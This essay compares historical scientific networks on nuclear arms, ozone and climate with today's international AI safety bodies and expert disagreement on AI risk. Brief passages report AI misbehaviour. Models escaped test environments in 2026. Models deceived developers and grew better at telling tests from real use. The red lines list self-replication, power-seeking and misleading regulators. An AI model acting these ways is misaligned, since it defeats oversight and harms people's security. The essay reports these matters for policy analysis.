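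The charge that people mistake this community for the whole profession has some basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is that 38 per cent of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is not a consensus, although many of the researchers who gave a lower figure may still think the risk deserves attention.

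Members of this community may agree because they share friends, funders and reading lists. If so, a hundred of them reaching the same conclusion is much weaker evidence than a hundred strangers reaching it. The community's distinct culture doesn't make it wrong, however, and Haas's expert networks were also small and shared values.

Support from outside the safety community would therefore be valuable, and people who work on the most advanced models are the obvious source. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Some signatories probably belong to the safety community, so the statement is not fully independent evidence, and a petition can't show how many colleagues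 chose not to sign. But it makes the concern harder to dismiss as one held only by people outside these companies.

O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that people close to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people further from it. In their survey, company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much. But those researchers worked at all kinds of firms and answered two years before the petition. Employees who see the newest models may have information that a typical company researcher in 2024 lacked.

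### Bengio, Hinton and their critics

The disagreement is just as wide among famous scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia. LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, is even more alarmed about the near future than Bengio and Hinton. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

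Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive at the slower pace at which people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow.

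Both sides therefore accept that progress is rapid, but they disagree about what happens once AI does most of the research. If Hinton is right, there may be little time to react, and the priority is to control the systems before they become too capable. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, society will have time to adapt, and governments should reform their institutions and make society more resilient, a defence the three consider badly neglected. A government could do both, but it would have to decide which to fund more heavily and whether a slowdown was justified.

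### Facts, forecasts and policy

Experts agree most easily on factual questions, such as whether a given model helps novices make a virus, because they can repeat the test. They may still disagree when the model is closed, because they can't all see the same evidence.

Researchers agree much less about forecasts, and individual forecasts are unstable. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents were given years and estimated the probability that this would happen by then. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the years. The date with a 50 per cent chance was 34 years away under the first wording and 17 under the second. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, respondents gave a combined forecast almost 70 years later than the one for tasks.

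Events can settle some of these disputes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on one forecasting panel gave an 81 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30 per cent. A proof would settle that disagreement, but waiting for events is too dangerous when the dispute is about human extinction.

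Researchers agree more about policy than their forecasts would suggest. Most of those in the 2023 survey wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority. Two-thirds of those in the 2024 survey thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's desire for more regulation. Agreement is weaker on more demanding policies, such as slowing development. Within the industry, OpenAI's chief scientist has called for voluntary slowdowns until companies share safety standards, while Anthropic has said that a pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce.

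Haas's theory requires agreement on causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim, but not on the probability of disaster. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2 per cent and another at 25 per cent. Both could recommend six weeks of testing before each release, because even a small chance of catastrophe is much worse than a short delay. They would probably disagree about a three-year pause. Experts can therefore give governments much the same advice on testing, disclosure and reporting accidents while disagreeing strongly about whether to stop development.

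The profession as a whole is further from meeting Haas's other conditions. Nearly a quarter of the answers in the 2024 survey were about how people, including criminals and careless users, use AI, whereas much of the safety community worries about what a model might do by itself. These beliefs about causes lead to different remedies, such as policing users or changing how companies train models. Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Forecasting is one of the safety community's central practices, but many of its critics think that asking experts for the probability of extinction produces no knowledge. Both groups could give a government the same answer about a test result and still leave it with no agreed way to decide how worried to be.

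## What scientists' networks achieved on nuclear weapons, ozone and other dangers

Scientists also disagreed about earlier dangers, but some of them still seem to have changed what governments did. The best-known cases are nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. Much of the evidence comes from participants, or from scholars who were looking for expert influence, so each case needs checking against the other reasons governments had to act.

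### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. The argument for doing so came from American strategists and scientists, who thought defences could make war more likely. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 200. The shield would be little use against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 800 of the other side's missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 200. The other side would therefore want more missiles, and in a crisis both would have a reason to fire early.

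*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how this argument became a treaty. Its developers included economists such as Thomas Schelling, analysts at the RAND Corporation (a think tank that worked for the US Air Force) and physicists who advised the president. They belonged to several factions but shared enough views to oppose rival schools, so members of a network apparently don't have to agree on everything. In the early 1960s, a 20,000-copy printing of one collection of their essays sold out, and the US government later based its negotiating position on their ideas.

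The Soviet side took longer to persuade. At a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva, according to histories that Adler cites, Western delegates often expected to win the argument by logic. In the early 1960s Soviet military planners still seemed uninterested in the technical approach, and some change came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected the argument.

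American scientists also struggled to persuade their own government. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, estimated that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on such matters opposed it, but the Johnson and Nixon administrations both announced plans to build a system.

Adler lists other reasons why Soviet leaders signed. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, wanted to lock in equality with the United States while they had it, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. A government that expected to lose a race in missile defence had good reason to sign even if the experts had not persuaded it. The evidence for the experts' influence is therefore stronger in Washington, where they supplied the reasoning behind the proposal, than in Moscow.

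### A national network whose ideas travelled

Adler stressed that this community was mostly American and that its ideas later spread to Soviet experts. The defenders' first premise, that researchers in the leading states already work closely together, may therefore be stronger than necessary. American and Soviet arms controllers had written almost nothing together. But they had a few places to meet, and some of the Soviet participants could judge a technical argument and relay it to officials at home.

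The most famous meetings were the Pugwash conferences. They began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet–American study group met for ten years from 1965. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but nobody can say how much it contributed itself, because several channels carried the same arguments at about the same time.

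*Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (Velikhov, 1989) credits Soviet scientists with persuading their leaders to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. Evgeny Velikhov was a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, so he was describing the success of a group he belonged to. His account is still plausible, partly because the scientists' advice was cheap to follow. When President Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983, they recommended simple countermeasures instead of a Soviet version.

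If ideas can travel like this, a few good connections between American and Chinese researchers matter more for governance than the number of papers they write together. But a national network has to persuade its own government first. The American strategists' ideas entered the negotiations because the US government had adopted them, and an administration that rejects global governance of AI would block American scientists' ideas at that step. Chinese scientists might start the process instead if their government adopted their ideas.

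Contact between scientists doesn't guarantee results. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, made trips to China over more than 40 years and met its nuclear weapons scientists through a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. He played a key role in producing an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *Richard L. Garwin (1928-2025)*. China has still not accepted a treaty limit on its number of warheads.

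### Listening for nuclear tests

American and Soviet scientists worked together most closely on detecting nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty had banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make a test's seismic signal 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Soviet officials suspected that inspectors would be spies.

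Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Reagan declined to join. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three participants, recounts what followed. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries set up monitoring stations around each other's test sites. Velikhov obtained government approval within days. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). The first station in Kazakhstan opened on 9 July, six weeks after the two sides signed the agreement, and two more opened by the end of August.

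The stations recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally use for earthquakes, because small explosions are easier to detect at those frequencies. A Norwegian recording from 1979 had already revealed a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan this way (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). Cochran cited a calculation that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, would be enough to verify a ban on tests above about one kiloton, even if testers hid the explosions in caverns. The first data from Kazakhstan were consistent with the calculation's assumptions about how well the rock carried these signals.

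The project was also relevant to the Reagan administration's accusation that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty on underground tests. Seismologists estimate a test's yield from the magnitude of the waves it produces. The rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock beneath Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet test looks larger from a distance than an American test of the same yield.

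A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that the difference in rock adds 0.3 to the Soviet reading. An analyst who ignores the rock will overestimate the yield by a factor of

10^(0.3 / 0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A legal test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of 250. The Kazakh stations could help correct this error by recording American tests, whose yields the US government knew, to measure how much the seismic waves weakened on the way. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

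Both governments hindered the scientists' work. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet military made the scientists switch the stations off around each test, and delays in restarting them left the stations idle about half the time. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring yield, which uses the speed of the shock wave close to the explosion. Cochran thought that officials were promoting CORRTEX to appear active while avoiding a test ban.

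In 1988 the governments ran a project of their own, the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at the test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. They used seismic measurements and the kind of shock-wave method the US government had wanted. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit, and the 1974 treaty came into force. This is the clearest link between a joint experiment and a binding agreement, but the experiment was carried out by government weapons scientists on their leaders' orders. The private project may have helped by making foreign instruments near a Soviet test site seem normal.

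The private project's effect on a full test ban is harder to judge. Von Hippel and colleagues say Soviet openness had a dramatic impact on the US House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to stop tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Support for a halt wasn't strong enough in the Senate to force one until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which gave senators a much bigger reason to stop testing. Negotiators completed a comprehensive ban in 1996. It has never entered into force, because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues say every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied since 1998. The Trump administration has accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but has offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous evidence against China.

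Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, write that unreliable monitoring had been both a reason for mutual distrust and a pretext for delay. Better seismology could address the distrust, but politicians who used monitoring only as a pretext could find another one.

Some of the scientists' other methods worked but have gone unused. In 1989 a helicopter carrying a Soviet neutron detector found a nuclear warhead aboard a cruiser from up to 70 metres away, although American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear from conventional cruise missiles at sea without intrusive inspections. Another method uses trace elements in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. An American government laboratory confirmed that this method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has included it.

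A single scientist's influence is easiest to trace in a uranium deal between Russia and the United States. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a senior Soviet nuclear official that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Over the next two decades Russia did this with uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion. Neff had the idea, but both countries had their own reasons to adopt it, since Russia badly needed the money and American power stations could use the fuel.

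### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase these chemicals out.

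In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews to argue that a transnational network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected when governments acted on CFCs and how strictly. Its members gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained control of some official decision-making channels. Haas thought their greatest achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because other governments and firms then had to adapt.

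They managed this without a complete understanding of the chemistry. Scientists knew of at least 240 relevant reactions and processes, but most models included no more than about 150. In April 1987 a scientific meeting in Würzburg, Germany, compared the models' predictions under different controls, which gave the negotiators forecasts to use in their arguments. When the negotiators signed the protocol that September, scientists were still establishing that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole.

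It is hard to decide who belonged to the network. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the community Haas described, includes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If Benedick was a member, the community influenced American policy almost by definition. The interesting question is why the American government let someone with the community's views negotiate for it.

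Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies. The solution to ozone depletion was mainly technological, so the companies that could supply it had a central role. Falkner accepts that regulation pushed firms to innovate, but thinks scholars who focus on states miss the power firms got from their technology. American producers also had a commercial reason to want a treaty. Their government had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and they feared further rules at home that their European competitors would escape.

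British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, but Britain was also a major CFC producer, and its government was among Europe's strongest opponents of deep cuts until 1988. Good science at home was evidently not enough to win the government's support. However, DuPont had largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of American regulation faded, and resumed when the threat returned. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of political pressure that scientists had helped create. The scientists' work probably explains why governments wanted rules at all, and industry's interests explain why the rules were so easy to accept and tighten.

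### Climate change

Many people hoped to repeat this success with climate change. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) presented lessons from scientists, diplomats and activists who had worked on the ozone agreements. Some experts worked on both problems. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist in Haas's ozone network, later chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists have assessed the evidence for governments since 1988.

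That panel has produced a broader scientific consensus than the ozone negotiators had in 1987. Governments responded with treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. The United States never ratified the 1997 treaty and has left the 2015 one twice.

Ozone depletion and climate change differ most in what a solution costs and who pays. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and oil companies can't easily earn as much from solar panels that other companies make. Scientists have still had some influence on climate policy, since governments would hardly have adopted temperature targets or subsidised clean energy without them. Those subsidies helped to make solar power cheap, and states have found it easier to promise emissions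 cuts as the alternatives to fossil fuels have improved. But governments have not done enough to meet the temperature targets that scientists helped to set.

### Atomic energy in 1946

The scientists who proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 understood the technology better than almost anyone. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was the main scientific influence on a US government report that March. The report proposed that an international agency run the uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. No country would be allowed to have such a plant, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a national plant was peaceful.

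Bernard Baruch presented an altered version of the scientists' design to the United Nations in June. The United States would hand over its atomic weapons production, but only once controls were in place, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the existing American bombs destroyed first. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and the scientists' design didn't solve that problem. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous offer would have worked, but Stalin seems unlikely to have given up the bomb while the Americans knew how to make one.

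In 1946 the scientists also had no partners in Moscow who could openly argue for the plan. This supports the idea that a network needs members on both sides, at least before governments reach an agreement.

### Soviet biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the treaty's arrangements failed to detect this and defectors exposed it.

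Soviet scientists could influence the state as well as suffer under it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. His case shows that experts can make a danger worse when their government listens to them.

Contact between scientists did not at first reveal the cause of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading campaigner against biological weapons, initially found this explanation plausible. In the 1990s, once Russia allowed an investigation, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been and showed that the anthrax had drifted from a military facility. Access let him correct a mistake that even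 good scientists can make when a government controls their evidence.

Wasil and colleagues recount that states later negotiated over how to verify compliance with the convention, but the United States rejected a proposed method because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

### What separates success from failure

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most. The judgements about cost are approximate.

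| Case | Evidence of harm | Checking compliance | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Theoretical, though everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do | Satellites could see large radars and launchers | Low, with savings for both sides | A treaty in 1972, which the United States left in 2002 |
| Nuclear testing | Measurable fallout from tests above ground | Seismic stations, supported by other sensors | Moderate for states developing new warheads | A partial ban in 1963, and a full ban in 1996 that is widely observed but not in force |
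| Ozone | Measured losses | Production and trade records | Low once substitutes were available | Nearly complete phase-out of CFCs |
| Climate | Measured warming | Fairly good estimates of emissions | High for many industries and countries | Treaties, but insufficient cuts |
| Atomic energy in 1946 | Two destroyed cities | An international agency would have run the dangerous plants | Very high for both powers | No agreement |
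| Biological weapons | Well known | No inspections | Low for states that didn't want the weapons | A treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke |

Clear evidence of harm was evidently not enough, since governments had it on nuclear weapons in 1946 and have it on climate now. Reliable checks haven't produced sufficient action on climate either, though their absence helped the Soviet Union cheat on biological weapons. In the successful cases, governments could also comply without giving up something they considered essential. Six cases are too few to establish which condition matters most, especially because scholars tend to study networks that became famous.

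Timing and personal access mattered too. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev after joining him on a trip to Britain in 1984, a few months before Gorbachev took power. The scientists already had proposals and foreign partners when a leader who wanted them came to office. Access can also lose its value when politics changes. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, finds that a network of scientists and strategists supported promising programmes, many of which later faltered.

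Experts succeeded mainly where states had other reasons to agree, so sceptics could accept most of this record. But states with reasons to agree can still lack a workable proposal. The scientists often supplied the proposal, the measurements or the argument that a restriction would serve both sides.

### How AI compares

AI has no single measure of danger like the thickness of the ozone layer. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 harmed other people's security, but researchers disagree about whether these incidents are early signs of a catastrophe. The missile defence case suggests that governments can act on a theoretical danger, but they knew what a nuclear warhead would do to a city and only had to accept an argument about what might cause a war. Experts still disagree about what disaster, if any, AI could cause.

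A limit on AI would also be harder to define. Shaw and colleagues note that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes, which inspectors can't count as they count missiles. Inspectors can count chips and may one day be able to check large training runs. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whom Shaw and colleagues cite, argue that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both. An inspection thorough enough to tell those uses apart may reveal too much. Nuclear tests were much easier to distinguish from civilian activity, because a large nuclear explosion has few peaceful purposes.

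No one has yet found AI's equivalent of a CFC substitute, a way of building AI that is nearly as useful as current methods, much safer and not much more expensive. If someone did, companies might support rules requiring it, as DuPont eventually supported limits on CFCs. Until then, governments will see limits on the most capable systems as more like limits on fossil fuels than limits on CFCs. Less demanding rules, such as testing before release or reporting accidents, would cost much less and are more likely to be adopted.

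Rivals might also reduce the risk of going first by taking small steps and waiting for the other side to reciprocate. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends applying this Cold War idea to AI. The idea has a mixed record on nuclear testing. In 1958, President Eisenhower joined a Soviet testing pause within five months, but President Reagan never joined Gorbachev's.

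Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most advanced AI. McNamara argues that this puts AI experts closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes, and that large sums of money may distort their advice. Governments also depend on these companies for technology that their armed forces want. But private ownership isn't always an obstacle. Private companies made CFCs, and it helped that there were few of them. Few companies can train frontier models either, so a treaty wouldn't have to cover many at first. But DuPont could stop selling CFCs and remain a chemical company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build advanced AI.

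The worst problem may be that treaties take far longer to agree than AI models take to replace. The ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the missile defence treaty came about as long after American strategists had worked out the main ideas. AI developers can replace their best models several times a year. Scientists can sometimes keep up, as the seismologists did when they opened a station in Kazakhstan within six weeks, but the Senate took six years to act on the test ban. The Montreal Protocol partly solves this problem by letting its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body revise its tests and thresholds, provided governments had first agreed to be bound by them.

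## What international scientific bodies on AI risk have produced

Since 2023, four groups of scientists have published agreed texts about the risks of AI, though no treaty yet lets a technical body set tests or thresholds for it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings, and the Singapore Consensus comes from a conference that Singapore's government organises. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly appoints the newest group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Groups closer to governments generally recommend less.

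### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The organisers of the International Dialogues, not governments, choose who attends. They invite senior scientists from China and Western countries, along with some governance specialists. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that relies on donations, now runs the meetings with partner institutes. Participants spend a few days working on a short statement, and those who agree with it sign as individuals. No ministry has to approve the text, so participants can recommend whatever they like.

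Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Its joint statement urged governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level and independent audits of the companies that build them. It also urged developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. That target would be hard to check because each company would decide what counted as safety.

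In Beijing in March 2024 the group agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- acting to gain undue power or influence
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

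Some of these are much easier to test than others. An evaluator can set up a network and see whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but would struggle to say when influence becomes undue.

The next two meetings were about how to put red lines into practice. In Venice in September 2024, the signatories proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that a model wouldn't cross the lines. They also proposed that countries prepare together for an AI emergency, and that funds be set up for independent research on safety and verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories cited new evidence that models could deceive their developers. They called for safety assurances before deployment, red lines that countries could verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design.

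These statements are better evidence of agreement between Chinese and Western experts than the surveys, because the signatories endorsed specific policies as well as expressing a general worry. Some of the Chinese signatories, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, also advise their government, which is the sort of access that Haas thought experts needed. But the organisers mostly invite people who already take the risks seriously, and anyone who dislikes a statement can decline to sign it. The dialogues therefore can't show how far the agreement extends beyond the participants.

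### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's project is less ambitious politically but more detailed technically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out which safety problems researchers should work on first. Its third lead writer was from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The text came out of a May 2026 conference, the second Singapore had organised on the subject. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute.

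More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in a personal capacity. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. This is unusual because it has become hard for engineers at Chinese and American AI companies to meet, though contributing to the same document doesn't mean they shared anything sensitive with one another. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also took part, as did people from the EU's AI Office and a research academy under a Chinese ministry. Nobody from a US government agency is on the list of contributors.

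The 2025 edition sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had convinced its contributors that prevention wasn't enough. Openly released models are the clearest example of the limits of prevention. They are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, and people can remove most of their safeguards once the weights are public. The 2026 edition calls for developers to test before release what a model can do if someone deliberately retrains it for harm. It also calls for better filtering of training data, currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. Since some dangerous models will become available anyway, it recommends defences against their misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

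A companion report on AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, goes beyond research priorities and sets out ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) and interruptibility. It also gives examples of what companies already do. A standards body could use much of this material as a first draft of a standard.

Casper and Mindermann describe the main text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Like Bucknall and colleagues, they argue that rivals can share most of this research without losing much competitive advantage. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, a better research agenda solves only part of the problem, because companies also need a reason to use the methods that already exist.

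### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair and a secretariat in the British government. The UK government published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

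Governments' nominees advise on the report, but its independent writers make the final decisions about its content. The writers summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work, and make no policy recommendations.

Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the competing views and the evidence behind each, rather than negotiating compromise wording. For instance, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages. It also reports that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough, or severe enough, to deserve attention now. The 2026 edition also lists the gaps in the evidence for each risk. This approach may frustrate a minister who wants to know whether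 to worry, but it gives sceptics less reason to reject the whole assessment and allows forecasts to be presented as less certain than test results.

The evidence had become more worrying by the 2026 edition. In 2025, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so good test results were less reassuring. At a session in February 2026, Bengio called the rapid rise of autonomous agents a notable change since the previous edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

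Britain, China and the European Union backed the 2026 report. The United States, whose companies build many of the most advanced models, had backed the 2025 edition but declined to support this one, *Time* magazine reported. Backing the report would have committed it to little, since a government need not accept any particular finding or act on it.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's panel has a broader membership and a stronger mandate. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out the panel's rules. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, meaning that no state objected strongly enough to ask for one.

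The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the secretary-general recommends a list of candidates, giving "due consideration" to those whom governments nominate, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular topics, but it can't assess military AI.

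More than 2,600 people applied to become members. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The 40 people he recommended hold 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany and eight from African countries. According to the United Nations, 19 are women and 21 are men.

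This time the United States asked for a vote. The United Nations recorded 117 states in favour of the list on 12 February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. The Inquirer reported that China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American representative said that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian states might influence, and complained that the selection hadn't been transparent. Particle News' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* attributes Ukraine's abstention to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

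The American argument about ceding authority over AI is weak when applied to the panel, because its members can't make rules. The complaint about selection is stronger, because three UN bodies reduced 2,600 candidates to 40 and states could only accept or reject the whole list.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

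### The preliminary report

The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, four months after that meeting. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the members prepared it over one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. UN staff helped draft it but answered to the panel on content. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

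The panel's central warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma: policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that people rarely measure whether they work.

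Much of the report covers matters that the other three groups treat briefly. Machine translation in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also notes that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local kinds of misuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. These examples suggest that scientists from poorer countries can sometimes change what international assessments cover, but they don't show that the same scientists can change what companies build.

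The panel is less careful in places. It reports that employment fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect, and it treats the contrast as evidence that institutions matter. That may be right, but the findings come from different teams using different data, and the American study covers only young workers, so the contrast could have other causes.

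The members were more cautious in the section on gaps in the evidence. They could not say with confidence whether AI's help with individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies. They found studies showing that AI lowers the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but concluded that the size of the danger is poorly understood. Governments deciding how strictly to regulate models with knowledge of biology will therefore get only limited help.

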